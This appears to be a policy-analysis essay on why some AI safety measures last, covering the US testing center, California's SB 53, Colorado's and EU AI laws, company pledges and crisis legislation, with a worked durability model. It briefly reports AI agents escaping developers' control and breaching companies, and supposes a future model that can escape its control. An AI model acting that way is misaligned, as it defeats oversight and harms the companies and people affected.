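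By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it still had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The institute's survival should count as dilution, because its work continued but the public and Congress could learn much less from it.

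Support from both parties did not prevent this. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna's letter raised similar concerns two months later.

Useful skills did not protect every agency either. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Trump's June 2026 order then gave the agency a role in setting up the new tests. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research group, notes that Patashnik's case studies also found that administrative capacity was not enough to sustain a reform.

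Britain's institute has fared better than the American center, although it has no more legal power to regulate. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The British institute also has close links to the prime minister and the intelligence services. An office's skills seem to protect it best when senior officials rely on it, and whether they do is a political choice.

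### Events that revive demand

Anthropic's Mythos model did more to bring back federal pre-release testing than any surviving part of the 2023 order. Even after Mythos, the Brennan Center reports, Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order that gave the government 90 days with a model, because he was concerned about innovation. The final order allowed up to 30 days.

The July attacks, in which rogue agents breached companies, can't explain why the White House's testing framework exists, because the June order had already set a deadline for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed the framework weeks after the attacks.

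Those attacks involved agents escaping their developers' control, one of the dangers named in the 2023 order, but by early December they had not led to a federal duty to report such incidents. Mythos, by contrast, threatened the government's own computer systems, and Trump could respond with an order. A general reporting duty for companies would need legal authority, which would be most secure if it came from Congress.

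An event can also bring back a function in a form that its earlier supporters dislike. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result in June as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Events explain only why a policy returns, so the survival of an earlier version needs another explanation.

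### Whether measures last because they ask little

The rival explanation is that the surviving measures lasted because they are weak. Most of the duties California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53, such as yearly audits, would have let outsiders check or stop a company's work. Most of the duties it kept require the company to provide information.

Measures that changed after adoption show a similar pattern. Colorado kept notices to the public but dropped the duty to guard against discrimination, and Anthropic kept its reports but dropped its promise to pause. If a measure must be weakened this much to last, its durability is worth much less to safety advocates.

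The 2023 order's reporting duty is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It only required companies to provide information, as SB 53 mostly does, but it still ended. This suggests that mild requirements do not protect a measure if a hostile president can revoke it alone.

The EU's duties on the most capable models are evidence that strict measures can also last. They demand more than SB 53 and carry larger fines, but the 2026 amendment left them unchanged. However, the Commission could not yet impose those fines when lawmakers decided to keep the duties, so companies had not felt their full effect.

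Freitas-Groff also checked whether policies persist because they are unimportant. He rated the impact of each policy in his sample and collected official forecasts of its effect on state budgets. Neither measure predicted how persistent the policy was. His ratings were subjective, and probably few of the referendums resembled AI regulation, but weak policies were not clearly more persistent than strong ones.

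Better evidence would come from changing a measure's legal form without changing its content. Congress may make such a change for the testing center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the center into law. Transformer's account suggests that the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work, with a little more money. If the bill passed and a later administration wanted to close the center but failed, the center's legal form would be a more likely explanation than its mild content.

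SB 53's revenue threshold offers another test. Developers with revenue just above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, while similar developers just below the threshold can stop following theirs at any time. If companies below the threshold abandoned their frameworks and those above it did not, we could attribute the difference to the law. There may be too few companies near the threshold for a statistical comparison, but even two or three would be informative.

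To test whether a duty's strictness affects how long it lasts, researchers would need a statute with both strict and mild duties. Illinois has one, which requires audits, the stricter duty, starting a year after incident reporting. If the legislature removed the audits but kept the reporting, legal form could not explain the difference, because both duties are in the same statute. The audits' later start date might explain it, so the test would be more reliable if the challenge came after 2028, once companies had paid for their first audits.

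## Whether quick adoption costs durability

Safety advocates often have to choose between a measure they can get soon and one that might last longer. Some of the AI record fits the idea that quick measures are more fragile, but the record is too small to confirm it.

### How long each measure took

The adoption times below run from the first formal proposal to the day the measure became law or policy. An executive order has no formal proposal, so the count for the 2023 order starts that July, when the White House said it was drafting the order. Ages are as of December 5, 2026.

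| Measure | Time to adopt | Time until first reversal or dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | 37 days | 468 days (postponed), then replaced after 727 |
| 2023 executive order | About 3 months | 448 days (revoked) |
| SB 53 (California) | About 9 months | None in 432 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 289 days to signature, 387 to the final text | None in the 253 days since the final text |
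| EU AI Act | About 39 months | 725 days (high-risk duties postponed) |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No public proposal | About 13 months (wider exception), then dropped after 889 days |

The Colorado dates come from Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). For New York, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the bill's introduction to March 5, 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) dates Governor Hochul's signature to December 19.

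The 2023 order and Colorado's act fit a trade-off between speed and durability, since both were adopted quickly and did not last. The EU AI Act took longer to adopt than any other measure, yet lawmakers postponed much of it before it applied. California passed SB 53 in less than a quarter of that time, and the law has not changed.

The trade-off between quick adoption and durability also doesn't hold within the EU act. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, even though the high-risk duties had been in the bill longer.

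SB 53, however, is still younger than the order, Colorado's act and the EU act were when each was first cut back.

The time between a bill's introduction and its signature is also a poor measure of how much work went into a law. By the dates in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, Colorado's replacement act took 13 days, but a working group had been preparing it since the previous autumn. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the group included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and attorney general. California had already spent most of 2024 debating SB 1047, and SB 53 took nearly 20 months if counted from the earlier bill's introduction.

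Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act before its text was final, as she often does with bills, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). In her memo on the bill, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Why the AI cases cannot settle it

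Only three of the government measures have been cut back so far, and the one that took longest to adopt also went longest before its first cut. That would happen one time in three even if speed of adoption made no difference. By a standard formula for survival studies, a sample with equal numbers of quick and slow measures would need about 65 endings to give a four-in-five chance of detecting that quick adoption doubles the rate at which surviving measures end.

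The main difficulty is that speed and legal form go together, and a larger sample would not change that. An order is quick both to sign and to revoke because a president can act alone. If Biden had spent two years consulting before he signed, Trump could still have revoked the order on his first day. A statute that Congress passed in a week would be as hard to repeal as one that took a decade, if the same people wanted to keep it.

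Quick adoption and a short life can go together without one causing the other. Isolating the effect of speed requires comparing measures with the same legal form. For AI statutes, that leaves those of Colorado, California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which differ in many other ways, including how many businesses they cover. Illinois's law is also only five months old.

### Hurried laws in other countries

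Ukraine's parliament passed 51 laws in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion began. In *Legislation At the Tank's Point*, the Agency for Legislative Initiatives found that only 17 of them were unchanged 18 months later. By then, parliament had amended only five of the 27 laws it passed in March 2021, despite having had a year longer to do so.

Some of the wartime laws had obvious mistakes. One amended a baby food law that had been invalid for almost six months, and another replaced words that did not appear in the law it was changing. But the war also kept changing what the country needed, so parliament would have had to revise many carefully written laws too.

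Hungary is a peacetime example. Under the government elected in 2010, bills took an average of 41 days from submission to publication as law, compared with 56 to 84 days under earlier governments. Corruption Research Center Budapest's *A magyar törvényhozás minősége* (2014) found that parliament amended 26.1 percent of the laws from 2011 within a year. The share ranged from 4.3 to 17.1 percent for laws from 2006 to 2010. The center links the change partly to bills from individual members of parliament, which can skip the usual consultation.

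However, Parliament amended 11.3 percent of the new government's laws from 2010 within a year, which was not unusually high. A majority strong enough to pass a law in 41 days can also amend one easily, so the high amendment rate for 2011 may reflect the government's power as much as its haste.

The broadest study, Brenner and Fazekas's *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (2021), followed more than 2,500 laws in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom from 2006 to 2012. It found weak evidence that laws passed more quickly were slightly less likely to be amended. Doubling a law's time in parliament was associated with a rate of first amendment about 7 percent higher. Long debate may improve a law, but it can also be a sign that the law has determined opponents.

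Impact assessments, which are formal studies of a bill's likely effects done before it passes, had a much clearer association with stability. Laws that had one were first amended at a rate 32 to 42 percent lower than laws without one, depending on the other factors in the model. Governments did not choose at random which bills to assess, so the assessments may not have caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that supporters in a hurry have more reason to worry about skipping preparation than about how long a bill spends in the legislature.

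Brenner and Fazekas also found that laws were most likely to be amended for the first time in their first 20 to 30 months. If American state laws follow the same pattern, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are still in the period when a first amendment is most likely. All these studies count amendments of any kind, though, including those that strengthen a law.

### Coffee and Romano on laws passed in a crisis

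The law professors Coffee and Romano agree that Congress passes financial laws mostly in the period just after a crisis, but disagree about what happens to those laws afterward.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore usually out-lobby investors. After a crash, public anger lets ambitious politicians organize investors for a while, and Congress passes a reform. Once attention fades, agencies carry out the law hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

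He adds that preventing a systemic crisis is a "political orphan". Even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks, because safer lending can mean less lending and fewer jobs. Preventing an AI catastrophe has a similar problem, since many of the people at risk also want cheaper and better AI products.

If Coffee is right, advocates who let a crisis pass while they write a better law may end up with no law and gain no durability from the delay.

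But the history Coffee recounts includes hurried laws that lasted. After the 1929 crash, Congress passed the federal securities laws and the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. These stayed largely intact for about half a century, whereas Dodd-Frank started losing parts within a few years. Both sets of laws followed a crash quickly, so speed cannot explain the difference. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains and that the reforms fitted those villains better.

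In the same essay, Coffee observes that Europe reformed its financial rules more slowly than the United States after 2008 and then did not retreat. He thinks this is because no single election can change the EU's direction. The AI Act was also adopted slowly, but the Commission proposed postponing its high-risk duties less than 16 months after it entered into force.

Romano has nearly the opposite concern, that laws passed in haste are worse and last too long. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano (2014) argues that legislators in a crisis have to act before anyone understands its causes, so they adopt proposals that were already available. The law is then hard to correct because a repeal can fail at many points. For example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, and it took eight years to exempt even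 the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in the act.

Romano therefore wants crisis laws to have a sunset clause, so that they expire after five or six years unless Congress passes them again. Before the deadline, a panel of independent experts would judge each law by criteria written into the law and recommend repeal, revision or renewal. If the responsible committees did not act in time, the recommendation would automatically go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

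Coffee objects that the financial industry would dominate the review, and that Congress and the agencies usually fix excessive rules fairly quickly. Romano answers that a public review in Congress would be harder for one industry to dominate than the technical work of agencies, and that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on the other side. Some evidence comes from the 35 states that adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews led states to close some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked. Romano acknowledges that research on these reviews is limited and mostly qualitative.

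Coffee and Romano are partly describing different things, and both descriptions fit Dodd-Frank. The text of a federal statute is hard to change, as Romano says, but officials can weaken its enforcement much sooner, as Coffee says.

A sunset clause has some appeal for AI, where a definition can go out of date within a year. But supporters would need a majority to renew the law, while opponents would only have to block that vote instead of winning a majority for repeal. AI safety has fewer organized defenders than financial regulation does, so Romano's answer about unions and pension funds is less reassuring for AI. A required review without an expiry date would provide most of the same information with less risk to the law. SB 53 already has a version of this, in which a state department sends the legislature recommended changes.

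### A worked example

A simple formula can show when a quick, fragile measure is worth more than a slow, durable one. It needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the measure is adopted at all;
- *d*, the delay before adoption, in years;
- *h*, the hazard rate once it is in force;
- *T*, the number of years that matter to the person choosing.

The expected number of years in force is then

*p* × (1 − e^(−*h*(*T* − *d*))) / *h*

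After adoption, *T* − *d* years remain. If the hazard *h* is constant, the chance that the measure is still in force *s* years after adoption is e^(−*hs*). Adding up that chance over the remaining years gives the fraction in the formula, and multiplying by *p* accounts for the chance that the measure never passes. Because *h* is a continuous rate, a value of 0.5 means about a 39 percent chance of ending within a year, and 0.05 means about 5 percent.

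Suppose an executive order has an 80 percent chance of adoption, takes half a year and has a hazard of 0.5. A statute has a 30 percent chance, takes two years and has a hazard of 0.05. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Years from now | Expected years in force by then: order | Expected years in force by then: statute | Chance of being in force at that moment: order | Chance of being in force at that moment: statute |
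|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 23% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 8% | 26% |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2% | 22% |
| 20 | 1.60 | 3.56 | Under 1% | 12% |

Over five years the order gives more expected protection, but over twenty years the statute gives more than twice as much as the order. Their expected protection is equal at about eight years. Someone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous within a few years, and thinks little done afterward will matter, should therefore lean toward the order. Expecting a longer period of risk is a reason to lean toward the statute.

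The last two columns complicate this advice. Total years in force are the right measure if the danger is spread evenly over time. But if it is concentrated in one critical period, such as the months when a company first builds a model that can escape its control, the instrument needs to be in force during that period. By that test, the statute does better than the order after only two and a half years. On these numbers, a person who expects the critical period in five years should still prefer the statute, even though that is a short timeline by most standards.

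The results depend heavily on the hazard assumed for the order, which is far above the historical average because it is meant for a prominent order that the other party dislikes. With the 11 percent chance of revocation per presidential term that Lowande and Poznansky found, *h* would be about 0.03. The order would then give almost 12 expected years over twenty, and more expected years than the statute over any period.

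A constant hazard is also unrealistic for an order, because the risk of revocation is low while its author is in office and rises sharply at an inauguration. Suppose a hostile successor is certain to take office at the next inauguration and revoke the order that day. If advocates start work at the beginning of a presidential term, the order would be in force for an expected 2.8 of the next five years. If they start a year before the inauguration, the expected time falls to 0.4 years, less than half the statute's figure. Biden signed the 2023 order with less than 15 months of his term left.

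The chance of passage matters as much as durability. Over five years, the statute would need a 51 percent chance of adoption to match the order, but over twenty only about 13 percent. The formula also counts every year in force equally, although a year under a statute that imposes real duties may be worth several times as much as a year under an order that mostly calls for reports.

### Stepping stones or substitutes

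Advocates can often seek both measures, so the harder question is whether winning the quick one changes the odds for the slow one. In the example, the order adds 1.6 expected years over twenty, and each 10-point fall in the statute's chance of passing costs about 1.2. The order is worth having unless it cuts the statute's chance from 30 percent to below about 17 percent. (This counts years when both are in force twice, which favors the order somewhat.)

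The best evidence that quick measures help is that later laws reused their contents. For example, the 2023 order's computing threshold reappeared in SB 1047 and then in SB 53, which became law eight months after Trump revoked the order. Legislators did not have to invent a definition of a frontier model, and developers had already had time to get used to this one. The threshold might have spread without the order, since others could have proposed it.

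Company pledges also shaped statutes, since the state laws build on the safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Companies still choose those standards, so the laws share a weakness with the pledges.

An earlier law can also limit later ones or give them something to build on. New York cut its bill back to match California's law. Illinois added audits but took much of the rest of its law from California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

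The argument that quick measures hinder lasting ones rests mostly on research about environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation when told about fairly modest voluntary programs by companies, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined. The White House commitments came close to meeting that condition among the leading American developers, though Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

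A pledge can also delay a law without preventing it. In Egorov and Harstad's economic model (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, 2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The effect of a delay again depends on the period considered. If the statute in the worked example took three years instead of two, it would lose almost a third of its expected years in force over a five-year period, but only about 4 percent over twenty years.

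There is slight evidence that executive and voluntary measures have substituted for AI legislation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he mentioned that the federal AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national-security risks. The James Madison Institute later cited the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing as an argument against new laws. But California's legislature had passed SB 1047 while both the federal order and the White House commitments were in force, so neither had ended its support for regulation. Congress passed no frontier AI law in that period, but it might not have passed one without the order either.

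A quick measure can also tie an issue to one party. Trump campaigned against the 2023 order, and he might have paid less attention to a bill with sponsors from both parties. But the order does not seem to have made AI safety a lasting partisan cause, since nearly all Republican senators voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. A year later Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models, which suggests that he objected mostly to Biden's order and not to the government examining the models.
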